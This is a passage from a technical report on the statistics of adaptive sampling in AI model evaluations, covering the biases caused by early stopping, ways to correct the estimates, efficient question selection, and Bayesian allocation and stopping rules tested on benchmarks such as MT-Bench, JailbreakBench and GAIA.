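Stopping early on prompts with many failures biases the estimate upwards. Suppose the evaluator again starts with ten trajectories but now stops if four or more fail, and otherwise continues to 40. A prompt with a true risk of 30% then gets an average estimate of 34.2%, because a high early failure rate becomes the final estimate, while a low one is averaged with 30 more trajectories.

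If an evaluator samples until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of trajectories, the estimate has a much larger bias. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives its expected value as p · ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true risk. When the true risk is 10%, the estimate averages 25.6%.

They also give a formula that covers both directions. If N is the number of samples an option has received when the experiment stops, then

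bias = −Cov(observed rate, N) / E[N]

The covariance is positive when higher observed rates go with more samples, and the evaluator then underestimates the true rate on average. It is negative when higher rates go with fewer samples. The formula follows from the expected number of failures being p · E[N] under any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future outcomes, as long as E[N] is finite. In the ten-or-40 example at a 10% risk, the evaluator runs 29.5 trajectories on average and sees 2.95 failures. The ratio of these two averages is the true 10%, but averaging k/n across evaluations gives short evaluations as much weight as long ones.

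Shin and colleagues criticise the title of Nie and colleagues' paper as misleading for practitioners, because the negative bias holds for an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. Choosing which option to report after seeing the data adds a positive bias. This bias affects a benchmark's worst-case summary, even under uniform allocation. If 1,000 prompts all have a risk of 5% and each gets 20 trajectories, the highest observed rate is about 26% on average.

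When a mask drops prompts with either low or high failure counts, the biases partly cancel. In the 1,000-prompt example with one top-up, prompts with a true failure rate of 8% are reported as 7.6% on average. The evaluator almost never drops prompts with a true rate of 0.1% for high counts, so little offsets the downward bias, and they are reported as 0.007%. Individual reports can be far off even where the average is nearly right. Prompts with a true rate of 8% that the evaluator wrongly flags after 32 trajectories show an average failure rate of 23%.

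More data normally removes this kind of bias. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) derives conditions under which the sample average converges to the true mean despite adaptive sampling and stopping. But a prompt that clears after ten trajectories gets no more, so its estimate can't converge however large the total budget is.

### Pooled counts and per-prompt averages

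The way the evaluator combines results across prompts can cause a much larger error than early stopping does. Suppose a benchmark has 900 prompts with a 0% risk of failure and 100 with a 30% risk, so the average per-prompt risk is 3%. The evaluator runs ten trajectories on each prompt and, if any of them fails, runs more until that prompt has 100.

The 900 safe prompts stay at ten trajectories each, for a total of 9,000. About 97 of the risky prompts fail at least once and are extended to 100, and the other three stop at ten. Together the risky prompts receive about 9,750 trajectories and produce about 2,920 failures. Dividing all the failures by all the trajectories gives 15.6%, about five times the true average, because the risky prompts are 10% of the benchmark but receive 52% of the trajectories.

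Averaging the 1,000 per-prompt rates weights every prompt equally and yields 2.9%. The small remaining error comes from about three risky prompts for which sampling stopped after ten clean trajectories.

Pooling would be harmless if every prompt had the same risk, because total failures would then be in the right proportion to total trajectories. It would also be harmless under uniform allocation, where the pooled rate equals the average of the per-prompt rates. An evaluator who switches from uniform to adaptive allocation but keeps the code that divides total failures by total trajectories will therefore introduce the error without warning. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example with one top-up, the true average is 2.57%, the pooled rate is about 4.4%, and the average of the per-prompt rates is 2.46%.

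### Repairing the estimate

The simplest fix is to use only the initial batch. Every prompt received this batch regardless of the results, so k/n from those trajectories is unbiased. The estimate is less precise, however, because the evaluator ignores all the top-ups. For a single prompt at 8%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with 32 trajectories and 0.9 with 841. For a benchmark average, the loss of precision is often tolerable. In the 1,000-prompt example, the average is 2.57%, and estimating it from the initial batch alone gives a standard error of 0.07 points, which is smaller than the 0.11-point bias from averaging the final rates.

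The evaluator can also estimate the rates from fresh trajectories alone, as when confirming a verdict. Nie and colleagues tested a version in which the experimenter takes two samples at every step, one to guide later choices and one to estimate the mean. In their short experiments, this estimate had a mean squared error 1% to 35% higher than that of the biased averages for the same total number of samples, because the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

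A third repair uses the top-ups without any new sampling. The result of the first trajectory, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, is an unbiased estimate of p, though a very noisy one. The evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging it over every order of results that would have led to the same final n and k under the stopping rule. The estimate becomes

(orders that begin with a failure) / (all orders that reach this n and k)

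For the ten-or-40 rule, there are C(40, k) ways to place k failures among 40 trajectories. The C(30, k) ways with all the failures after the tenth trajectory are impossible, because the evaluator would have stopped. Of the remaining orders, C(39, k − 1) begin with a failure, so the estimate is

C(39, k − 1) / (C(40, k) − C(30, k))

Prompts that stop after ten clean trajectories still get an estimate of 0%. The estimate is unbiased if its expected value, the sum of each possible value times its probability, equals p. The denominator cancels in each product, leaving the sum of C(39, k − 1) · p^k · (1 − p)^(40 − k) over k from 1 to 40. Factoring out p leaves the probabilities of a binomial distribution with 39 trials, which add up to 1, so the expected value is exactly p.

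Individual estimates can be far above the observed failure rate. One failure in 40 gives an estimate of 10% instead of 2.5%, two give 11.3% instead of 5%, and ten give 25.9% instead of 25%. The large upward adjustment at low counts offsets the evaluations that stopped at 0%. The estimator is therefore suitable for averaging over many prompts but describes any one of them poorly. For a single prompt with a true failure rate of 10%, its root-mean-square error is 7.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the biased k/n and 9.5 for the initial batch alone. At very low risks it is no more precise than the initial batch. The evaluator also has to know the stopping rule well enough to count the possible orders, which is impractical under APT because each prompt's next trajectory depends on all the other prompts.

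The fourth repair is *inverse-probability weighting*. The evaluator randomly keeps some of the discarded prompts, each with a known probability, and tops them up as if they had survived. If the probability is one in five, each kept prompt counts five times in the benchmark average because it represents itself and four other discarded prompts. Survivors count once, the other discarded prompts count zero times, and the evaluator divides the total by the full number of prompts. The expected result is the true average.

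This correction requires extra trajectories, and its large weights add noise. A kept prompt with 27 failures in 100 trajectories and a weight of 5 enters the sum as 135%. Nie and colleagues found that weighting by inverse probabilities raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the biased averages. They used a rule that picked a random option 10% of the time, so with five options an unpromising one could have a 2% chance of selection and a weight of 50. Raising the probability of keeping prompts that would otherwise be discarded avoids such large weights but saves less of the budget.

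The table applies each repair to the benchmark with 900 prompts at 0% and 100 at 30%, where the true average is 3%:

| Estimate of the average | Expected result | Standard error (percentage points) | Trajectories generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the final per-prompt rates | 2.92% | 0.07 | 18,700 |
| Initial batch only | 3.00% | 0.14 | 18,700 |
| Ten fresh trajectories per prompt | 3.00% | 0.14 | 28,700 |
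| Counting possible orders | 3.00% | 0.07 | 18,700 |
| Keeping a fifth of discarded prompts | 3.00% | 0.10 | 35,000 |

Counting possible orders is the best choice here because the risky prompts fail often enough for the top-ups to be informative. The uncorrected average is also reasonable, with a bias about as large as its standard error. The bias would matter more in a larger benchmark, because adding prompts shrinks the standard error but not the bias.

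Nie and colleagues propose another correction, which finds the means that best explain the data given the sequence of choices the experimenter made. It removed 82% to 98% of the bias in their short experiments and lowered the mean squared error in all of them. However, the experimenter has to add random noise to the selection rule before collecting the data, so the method can't correct an evaluation that has already finished.

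### Allocating trajectories for an average

If the evaluator wants the benchmark average and has no use for verdicts, the survivor mask sends trajectories to the wrong prompts. With n trajectories on each prompt, where n may differ between prompts, the variance of the estimated average is

(1/M²) · Σ p(1 − p)/n

One more trajectory on a prompt reduces its term in the sum by about p(1 − p)/n². The allocation is best when this reduction is the same for every prompt, which makes n proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single result. This allocation doesn't depend on the threshold τ, whereas for verdicts in the previous sections, n was proportional to 1/kl(p, τ), which is largest for prompts with p close to τ.

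For the 1,000-prompt example with a budget of 100,000, the allocations per prompt are:

| True risk | Prompts | Uniform | Best for the average | Best for a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 49 | 29 |
| 8% | 60 | 100 | 419 | 1,226 |
| 50% | 40 | 100 | 773 | 6 |
| Standard error of the average (percentage points) | | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.134 |

The largest difference is at 50%. A prompt at this rate is easy to place above the threshold, but its results vary the most and it contributes heavily to the error in the average. The threshold allocation makes the estimated average more than three times as noisy as uniform allocation would.

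In practice, the evaluator can estimate p from a pilot and then allocate fresh trajectories. In the benchmark with 100 prompts at 30%, ten fresh trajectories on each of the 1,000 prompts gave a standard error of 0.14 points. With the same total, giving five to each prompt with a clean pilot and 56 to each of the others reduces the standard error to 0.07 points. Every prompt must get at least a few, because giving none to the prompts with clean pilots and counting them as 0% would bring back the stopping bias.

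### Selecting questions from a benchmark

An evaluator who only needs an average can skip many questions. Several recent methods choose which questions to run, try each chosen question once, and give a confidence interval for the average. They correct for uneven selection with inverse-probability weighting, and they reduce the weighting's noise by first predicting every result.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, call their method Factorized Active Querying. It learns from the records of earlier models which questions tend to be answered correctly together, and predicts the new model's chance of success on each one. In every round the evaluator draws a question at random with unequal, known probabilities and runs the model on it. With N questions, the round's estimate of accuracy is

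average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N · probability of choosing this question)

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 questions and the average prediction is 80%. The evaluator draws a question that had a 1 in 500 chance of being chosen and a prediction of 90%, and the model gets it wrong. The correction is −0.9/(1,000/500), or −45 percentage points, so this round's estimate is 35%. A correct answer would have given 85%. The final estimate is the average over all rounds. Poor predictions make it noisier but don't bias it.

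Wu and colleagues also derive the ideal selection probabilities, which are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), as in the allocation above. Here the formula determines the probability of running a question at all, rather than the number of times to repeat it. In practice they combine this rule with one that favours questions that would improve the predictions, and give every question a minimum probability so that no weight becomes extreme.

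Given complete records of 2,200 earlier models, the method needed a quarter to a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling to produce intervals of the same width for about 2,200 newer models. On MMLU-Pro, a 12,000-question benchmark, 1,500 questions chosen by the method gave the same precision as about 7,500 sampled uniformly. The method's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the strongest alternative. The gains depend on the earlier records. With only 0.1% of the earlier results available, the advantage over the alternatives was modest and disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no earlier results, where the predictions came from a different benchmark, the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling.

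The interval covers the model's accuracy on the fixed bank, treating the result on each question as already determined, so it doesn't account for how results would vary if the evaluator ran the same question again. The 95% coverage is a large-sample approximation, though measured coverage stayed near 95%. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple bound valid at any sample size would give a margin of ±1.57 after 1,200 queries, which is too wide to be informative because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

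That interval is valid when the number of queries is fixed in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same predictions to build confidence sequences, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. This method also selects questions but does not repeat them to measure per-question risk, and its interval is for average accuracy on the question set.

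Clever selection brought little benefit in simulations with 500 questions and target widths of 5 to 15 percentage points. No selection rule was best throughout, and uniform sampling was often competitive. Even when the simulated evaluator knew the true probability of success on every question, one of the two kinds of confidence sequence tested worked much better with uniform sampling than with the rule designed to speed it up.

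The betting construction explains why. If some questions have very small selection probabilities, a surprising result on one of them gets a huge weight, so the gambler has to make small bets to avoid going into debt. For a candidate average of 50%, the largest allowed bet on a higher average is 0.67 under uniform sampling, but only 0.05 if the least likely question has a twentieth of the uniform probability. Smaller bets make the wealth grow more slowly, which can cancel the advantage of choosing informative questions. The paper is a preliminary version, and the algorithm Hsu and Shekhar ran checks candidate averages on a grid, which they describe as a heuristic that isn't valid in general.

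*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger savings with the same kind of interval, but the savings are in labels, a different resource. The method selects questions from a pool without replacement and uses e-processes to keep the interval valid at every check. It uses a small language model to help predict the result on each remaining question, and favours questions where the prediction is uncertain. On three benchmarks with pools of 68,000 to 128,000 questions, it reached an interval five percentage points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144.

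These savings apply only to judging, because the selection rule uses the tested model's outputs on the entire pool. They could help an evaluator who pays experts to label replies, but not one whose main expense is generating trajectories.

In the experiments in *CELEUS*, leaving out the weights that correct for uneven selection produced a persistent bias of about one percentage point on two of the benchmarks and about two points on the third. Even with the weights, the reported average is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the number of labels is fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead stops once the interval is narrow enough, the interval keeps its guarantee, but the average may be biased. In a separate simulation, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups questions based on earlier results, missed the true value 16.1% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%, compared with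 2.1% for CELEUS.

CELEUS gives one interval for the average over the pool and a wider one for the average over the population from which the pool was drawn. The extra margin shrinks as the pool grows. With the paper's settings, it is about 4.7 percentage points on each side for 1,000 questions and 0.6 for 68,000. A small benchmark therefore can't give a precise estimate for the wider population, even if the evaluator labels every question in the benchmark.

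### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

The three methods above treat each question as having a single result, but an evaluator may also want an average over several runs of each task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) select both tasks and repeat runs to estimate the average over a planned grid, such as 880 coding tasks with five runs each, when the budget covers only part of it.

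With a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator picks one run at random for each of the 880 tasks and a second run for 220 randomly chosen tasks. The evaluator makes all these choices before any result is known. The estimate averages within each task and then across tasks, so the tasks with two runs don't get extra weight.

The repeats mainly measure uncertainty. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average over the grid, but the evaluator cannot know this from single runs, so a valid interval must stay wide. If the evaluator runs 220 tasks twice and sees few disagreements, the unseen runs are unlikely to change the average much, and the interval can be narrower.

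Cheng and colleagues prove how much repeated runs can help when all the runs within each task agree. With M tasks and t repeats, the best achievable average width in the worst case is within a constant factor of 1/√(M(t + 1)). Without repeats, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the width. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, quadrupling cuts it to about a quarter. The limit also applies to evaluators who use earlier results to choose later runs, so adaptive choice can't improve this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

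In replays of recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the 1,100-run design gave narrower 95% intervals than uniform sampling from the grid for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. Reaching an average width of four percentage points for every configuration took a median of 1,100 runs, compared with 1,760 for uniform sampling.

The method did much worse on other data. For agents with up to two attempts per run, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. For runs of up to 1,000 responses, they were narrower in 27 of 528, and the median interval was about 50% wider. Allowing the method to skip some tasks to make room for more repeats also widened the intervals on LiveCodeBench by about 30%, even though in theory it should help when there are very few repeats. Evaluators should therefore test the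 design on earlier data of the same kind before relying on it.

The guarantee covers the average of the 4,400 planned runs, not the average of the underlying per-prompt risks. If the runs are independent, the evaluator can widen the interval to cover the underlying average by adding a margin for random variation in the runs. For 4,400 runs, this margin is about two percentage points on each side and adds a further 5% chance of error.

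The evaluator also has to choose the repeats before seeing any results. A top-up instead repeats the prompts whose first results were unclear, and Cheng and colleagues note that repeats chosen this way would need a separate proof of coverage.

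## Bayesian allocation and stopping

A Bayesian evaluator describes each prompt's unknown risk with a probability distribution and updates it after every trajectory. Kher and colleagues say that this distribution stays valid when earlier results determine which prompt the evaluator samples next. By contrast, an ordinary confidence interval needs correcting when the evaluator checks it repeatedly, and so does the estimate k/n when the sample size depends on early results. Whether the Bayesian distribution is enough depends on the starting distribution, the statistical model and the guarantee the evaluator wants.

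### A distribution for each prompt

The evaluator begins with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how plausible each risk is before any sampling. The risk is a probability, so the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) and mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Beta(0.5, 0.5), called the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

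Multiplying the prior by the binomial probability of k failures in n trajectories gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution. It is again a Beta distribution:

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Each failure therefore adds one to the first number and each clean trajectory adds one to the second. The posterior probability γ that the risk exceeds τ is the share of this distribution above τ. With a flat prior, γ equals the binomial probability of k or fewer failures in n + 1 trajectories at a risk of τ. If all 32 trajectories from a prompt are clean, the probability that its risk exceeds 10% is 0.9^33, or 3.1%. The evaluator becomes 95% sure that the risk is below 10% after 28 clean trajectories with no failures, one fewer than the one-sided exact limit requires.

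The five prompts used earlier, with 32 trajectories each, have these posteriors under a flat prior (the last column is explained below):

| Failures in 32 | Posterior | Mean risk | Probability above 10% (γ) | Expected drop in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 33) | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.00032 |
| 1 | Beta(2, 32) | 5.9% | 14.4% | 0.00205 |
| 5 | Beta(6, 28) | 17.6% | 89.4% | 0.00072 |
| 7 | Beta(8, 26) | 23.5% | 98.6% | 0.00002 |
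| 16 | Beta(17, 17) | 50.0% | over 99.99% | below 0.00001 |

The evaluator can combine these probabilities into a distribution for the number of prompts above the threshold. If the prompts are independent, the number follows the *Poisson binomial distribution*, which describes a sum of yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities. In this example, the probability that exactly three of the five prompts are above 10% is 75%, compared with 15% for four and 10% for two. The variance of the count is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over the prompts, or 0.26.

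For the average risk or the worst prompt, Kher and colleagues draw 10,000 random values from every prompt's posterior and compute the summary for each draw. This takes under a second for 100 prompts and needs no further trajectories.

### Greedy and Thompson sampling

Kher and colleagues choose each trajectory to reduce the variance of the count. Their *greedy* rule works as follows:

1. Give every prompt a prior.
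2. For each prompt, compute γ as it stands now, as it would be after one more failure, and as it would be after one more clean trajectory.
3. Average the two future values of γ(1 − γ), weighting them by the chance of each result. The chance of a failure is the posterior mean risk.
4. Subtract this average from the present γ(1 − γ). The difference is the expected drop in variance.
5. Run one trajectory on the prompt with the largest expected drop, update its posterior, and return to step 2.

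Take the prompt with one failure in 32. Its γ is 14.4%, so it contributes 0.1234 to the variance. Another failure would raise γ to 32.6% and the contribution to 0.2196. A clean trajectory would lower γ to 13.3% and the contribution to 0.1152. The chance of a failure is 2/34, or 5.9%, so the expected contribution after one more trajectory is

0.059 · 0.2196 + 0.941 · 0.1152 = 0.1214

The expected drop is about 0.0021, the largest of the five, and the evaluator samples this prompt next. If the trajectory is clean, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 33) and the expected drop falls to 0.0018. That is still the largest, so the evaluator samples the same prompt again. (In the same position APT, the thresholding algorithm that samples the prompt with the smallest index, would pick the prompt with five failures.)

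*Thompson sampling* changes only step 3. The evaluator uses a random draw from each prompt's posterior, instead of the posterior mean, as the chance of a failure. For the prompt with one failure, a draw of 3% gives an expected drop of 0.0051, while a draw of 12% gives an expected rise of 0.0043, in which case the evaluator would probably sample another prompt. The randomness spreads trajectories more widely. In the experiments by Kher and colleagues, Thompson sampling had no clear benefit, and the greedy rule was slightly more efficient.

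### A priority instead of a mask

A survivor mask based on one-sided 95% limits would stop sampling the prompts with 0, 7 and 16 failures, whereas the greedy rule keeps every prompt eligible. The expected drop is never negative, because the next trajectory leaves γ unchanged on average and extra information can't increase the expected variance.

In practice, the greedy rule differs most from a mask after early mistakes, which a mask never corrects. If a prompt with an 8% risk happens to fail seven times in 32 trajectories, the greedy rule lets the evaluator return to it and find the mistake. But the prompt's expected drop is only about one eighty-third of the leading prompt's, so an evaluator with a limited budget may never return to it.

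A priority also does not by itself limit how many generations one prompt can receive. For their repeated experiments, Kher and colleagues stored 100 labelled generations per prompt on two benchmarks. Their rules picked two JailbreakBench prompts so often that the researchers had to generate 200 more for each. A cap per prompt would prevent this, as it does with a mask.

A mask gives the evaluator a verdict for each resolved prompt. The greedy rule instead gives a distribution for the count and a probability for each prompt, and the evaluator still has to decide which probabilities justify a verdict.

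### Results on four benchmarks

Kher and colleagues tested both rules on four benchmarks, against a baseline that cycles through the prompts in order. They counted prompts whose pass rate exceeds a limit, so a 95% limit on refusals corresponds to a 5% risk threshold. The last column shows the share of the budget that the greedy rule saved in reaching and then maintaining the baseline's final accuracy.

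| Benchmark | Prompts | Model | What counts as a pass | Limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | GPT-4o mini, compared with GPT-4.1 nano | Judge prefers GPT-4o mini's reply | 75% | 48% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GPT-4o mini | Model refuses a harmful request | 95% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | GPT-5.4 mini | Agent completes a simulated household task | 90% | 47% |
| GAIA | 27 | GPT-5.4 nano with web search | Agent answers correctly | 90% | 40% |

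The headline figures are 43% to 44% fewer generations on the two agent benchmarks and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench. On GAIA, for instance, the greedy rule reduced the average error in the count to 0.5 after 8 generations per prompt, while the baseline needed 14.

These savings depend on what counts as the right answer. The main comparison measures error against the posterior an evaluator would hold after using every stored generation. At 10 generations per prompt, the baseline's error was 3.4 times the greedy rule's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When Kher and colleagues instead measured error against a simple count of prompts whose observed rate was above the limit, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. They had only 20 stored generations per prompt on these two benchmarks, so that count is noisy. The experiments therefore show that adaptive sampling reaches a full run's answer with fewer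 generations, but on the agent benchmarks they are weak evidence that it gets closer to the true count.

Repeated runs reveal things a single run can't. In one ALFWorld run at temperature 0, the agent failed four of the 15 tasks, but it solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 runs. On JailbreakBench, the posterior probability was 90% that, for at least one of the harmful requests, the model refuses less than 2% of the time.

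### Why the threshold mattered

On JailbreakBench, the greedy rule saved 54% to 84% at limits from 50% to 80%, but nothing at a 95% limit. The model refused almost all of the prompts almost every time, so most prompts belong on the safe side of any of these limits, but how long it takes to establish that depends on the limit.

With the Jeffreys prior used in these experiments, an evaluator needs about 38 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. The full budget was 50 generations per prompt, so even the easiest prompts would use most of their share and leave little to reallocate. To be equally sure that the rate is above 80%, the evaluator needs only about nine refusals in a row. The evaluator can then move roughly 40 generations per easy prompt to the few prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

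The change was not gradual. At a 90% limit, the greedy rule never reached and held the baseline's final accuracy. Across all four benchmarks, the greedy rule had a lower error than the baseline at 10 generations per prompt in 22 of the 25 combinations of benchmark and limit.

### Small budgets and comparisons

An adaptive rule can leave some prompts unsampled for a while, and until it samples them, their contribution to the count comes entirely from the prior. With a budget equal to one generation per prompt, the greedy rule had sampled every MT-Bench prompt, about two-thirds of the ALFWorld and GAIA prompts, and 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts. It had sampled every prompt by an average of two generations per prompt on the first three benchmarks and four on JailbreakBench.

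The prior still influences the result after every prompt has been sampled once or twice. Kher and colleagues repeated the analysis with five priors, from the flat Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which is concentrated near 0% and 100%. On JailbreakBench at two generations per prompt, the average error in the count differed by about 70 prompts out of 100 between the best and worst priors. The difference for the baseline was nearly as large, at 65. With so few generations and a strict threshold, the count depends mostly on the evaluator's assumptions. For example, if a model refuses a request in both of two runs, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is 14% under the flat prior but 82% under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

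To compare two models, Kher and colleagues add the models' expected drops for each prompt and run both models on the prompt with the largest total. If the greedy rule ran on each model separately, the models would receive different numbers of trajectories on the same prompt, and part of any difference between their estimated counts would come from the allocation. Adding the drops works because the variance of the difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances. It doesn't work for comparing worst prompts, because the minimum doesn't split into a separate term for each prompt.

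In a simulation with 50 prompts, one model was reliably better on ten of them. With 25 trajectories per model, the joint rule identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for the baseline. Separate greedy sampling did so in 92%, but gave the two models identical allocations in only 6% of runs. With 50 trajectories per model, the joint rule was correct in 99.4% of runs, the baseline in 93.9% and separate greedy sampling in 99.8%. The joint rule is a little less accurate than separate greedy sampling, but it compares the models using the same allocation.

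### Stopping when the interval is narrow

optstop, which AISI introduced in August 2026, also uses Bayesian intervals, but with the width rule described earlier, which ignores the side of a threshold on which the interval lies. (A Bayesian interval, or *credible interval*, contains the true value with a stated posterior probability.)

The rule applies to an *item*, which is one prompt with its repeated runs, and to a *grouping*, which is a set of items such as one model's attempts at one task. For groupings, optstop uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that the items' success rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the items. The estimate for an item with few runs therefore also uses information from the other items. When a grouping's interval is narrow enough, optstop skips all remaining runs in that grouping.

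Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting ran for its full 2,000 or so trials while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the short and full results came from the same data. Savings ranged from 57% to 97%, depending on the kind of score. They were 93% to 97% for continuous scores and 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores, the kind that matter for per-prompt risk.

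Those pass-or-fail savings almost certainly came from stopping whole groupings, because even if all ten runs of an item agree, its 97% interval is about 25 percentage points wide, far wider than the target of five.

Combining all nine settings, Pilditch estimated that stopping early changed scores by an average of +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. Positive and negative changes partly cancel in this average, such as the estimated changes of +0.007 and −0.011 in two of the pass-or-fail settings. Three settings were too noisy to show on their own that the change was negligible.

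#### The safeguard near zero

The main validation never triggered optstop's safeguard, a stricter width rule for estimated success rates below 1%, because the lowest success rate in any setting was about 5%. The evidence for the safeguard comes from a separate test on synthetic data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. In that test, the safeguard increased the number of trials from 120 to 910 and lowered the estimate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

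In that test, however, Pilditch set the safeguard to start below 10% instead of the default 1%. If optstop compares an estimate like 2.7% with the default limit, the safeguard will not start in time to prevent the early stop. The safeguard also applies only to low scores, so a model that scores 99.5% for safe behaviour would get no extra sampling. An evaluator looking for rare unsafe replies should therefore score unsafe replies as 1.

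AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends adopting the tool in stages. The evaluator first applies it to a finished evaluation, then runs it alongside a full one, and only then lets it stop runs. For rare failures, the first two stages would also show whether the safeguard starts when it should.

#### Coverage in simulation

Pilditch also simulated the model for pass-or-fail groupings with 20 to 100 items and ten runs each, without early stopping. For true averages between 10% and 90%, the 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

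Most of this shortfall seems to arise because optstop's interval is for the average success rate of the tested items, whereas the simulation compared it with the average of the population they were drawn from. In this simulation, the choice of items adds as much variance as the randomness of the runs, so a well-calibrated 94% interval for the tested items would contain the population average about 82% of the time. An evaluator who cares only about the prompts in the benchmark can expect better coverage than 80%, but one who wants to generalise to similar prompts needs a wider interval.

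### The stopping rule principle

Both methods rely on the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that the reason an experimenter stopped collecting data does not affect what can be inferred from the data. Pilditch cites this principle as a key reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop.

Suppose a prompt has two failures in 20 trajectories, and the second failure came on the last one. The evaluator may have planned to run 20 trajectories or to stop at the second failure. If p is the risk of failure on each trajectory, the probability of this result is 190 · p² · (1 − p)^18 under the first plan and 19 · p² · (1 − p)^18 under the second. A frequentist test of whether the risk is at least 25% gives a p-value of 9.1% under the first plan and 3.1% under the second, so the evaluator can reject that risk at the usual 5% level only under the second plan. The Bayesian posterior is the same under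 both plans, because the constants 190 and 19 cancel in Bayes' theorem. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses this pair of designs as its standard illustration.

Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, gives the general argument that a stopping rule doesn't change the posterior if, given the results so far, the probability of continuing doesn't depend on the unknown risk p. The probabilities of continuing then multiply the probability of the data by a factor that is the same for every value of p, so the factor cancels when the posterior is calculated.

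The condition fails if undisclosed results influenced the experimenter's choice of stopping rule. For example, if a developer chose an unusual rule because of a disappointing pilot that it never reported, that choice is itself evidence about the risk.

Statisticians have long disagreed about the principle. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the Bayesian Leonard Savage, who first heard it in 1952 and thought it a scandal that a professional could propose something so wrong. He later became so convinced it was right that he found it hard to believe anyone could resist it.

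The cancellation proves only that the posterior is the same under different stopping rules. Proving that the evaluator will be right 95% of the time when the posterior probability is 95% also requires a fixed prior, a correct model, and a success rate averaged over that prior.

#### A fixed prior

Some standard priors depend on the stopping rule, which makes the posterior depend on it too. According to *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), this happens with priors derived from Jeffreys' general rule. For a fixed number of trajectories, the rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5), but for stopping at a set number of failures it gives a prior proportional to 1/(p · √(1 − p)), where p is the failure probability. With two failures in 20 trajectories, the posterior mean of p is 11.9% with the first prior and 9.8% with the second. Kher and colleagues avoid the problem by using Beta(0.5, 0.5)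 whatever the allocation.

For individual items, optstop uses a prior that depends on the data. With an observed success rate r after n runs, the prior is Beta(a, b), where

a = max(2r · e^(−n/10), 0.5) and b = max(2(1 − r) · e^(−n/10), 0.5)

After five runs without a success, the prior is Beta(0.5, 1.21). It already leans toward low success rates because of those five results, which the evaluator then counts again as data. Pilditch acknowledges that this is not strictly a prior and that the stopping rule principle doesn't cover it, but he argues that its influence is negligible by the time an item's interval is narrow enough to stop sampling.

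The numbers support him when the target is strict. From the fourteenth run on, both maximums equal 0.5, so the prior is the Jeffreys prior. An item with no successes needs about 58 runs before its 97% interval is five points wide, even without the safeguard. With a target of 30 points, though, such an item could stop after about eight runs, while the data still affect the prior. The groupings use a fixed prior, so the objection does not apply to them.

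#### A correct model

The posterior is only as reliable as the model behind it, and adaptive sampling can make a wrong model more harmful. Kher and colleagues found an example when they extended their method to scores from 1 to 5. They simulated repeated scores from two AI judges and estimated, for each judge, how many of 100 replies had more than a 75% chance of scoring 5.

One statistical model assumes that each reply has an underlying quality and that repeated scores scatter around it. For some replies, repeated scores from one judge, Gemma-4-31B, were mostly very high or very low, a pattern this model can't represent. Adaptive sampling concentrated on those replies. The posterior became narrow around a wrong value, and the 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs.

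A more flexible model, which gives each score its own probability, avoided this problem, and its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of runs with adaptive sampling. The problem arises when an evaluator adds assumptions about how prompts resemble each other, but not for a single pass-or-fail prompt with independent trajectories, where the binomial model is correct.

#### An average over the prior

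Suppose a prompt's true risk is exactly 10%, and the evaluator uses a flat prior and stops once the posterior probability that the risk is below 10% reaches 95%. This first happens after 28 trajectories with no failures, 45 with one, or 60 with two. The chance of wrongly clearing the prompt is 5.2% at the first of these points and 9.8% by the third. As with an ordinary confidence interval, this chance approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps sampling indefinitely.

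Classical statisticians treat this behaviour as decisive against the strong likelihood principle, which implies that stopping rules are irrelevant to inference. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) cites David Cox, who thought the same behaviour in a test of the mean of a normal distribution was enough to refute the principle.

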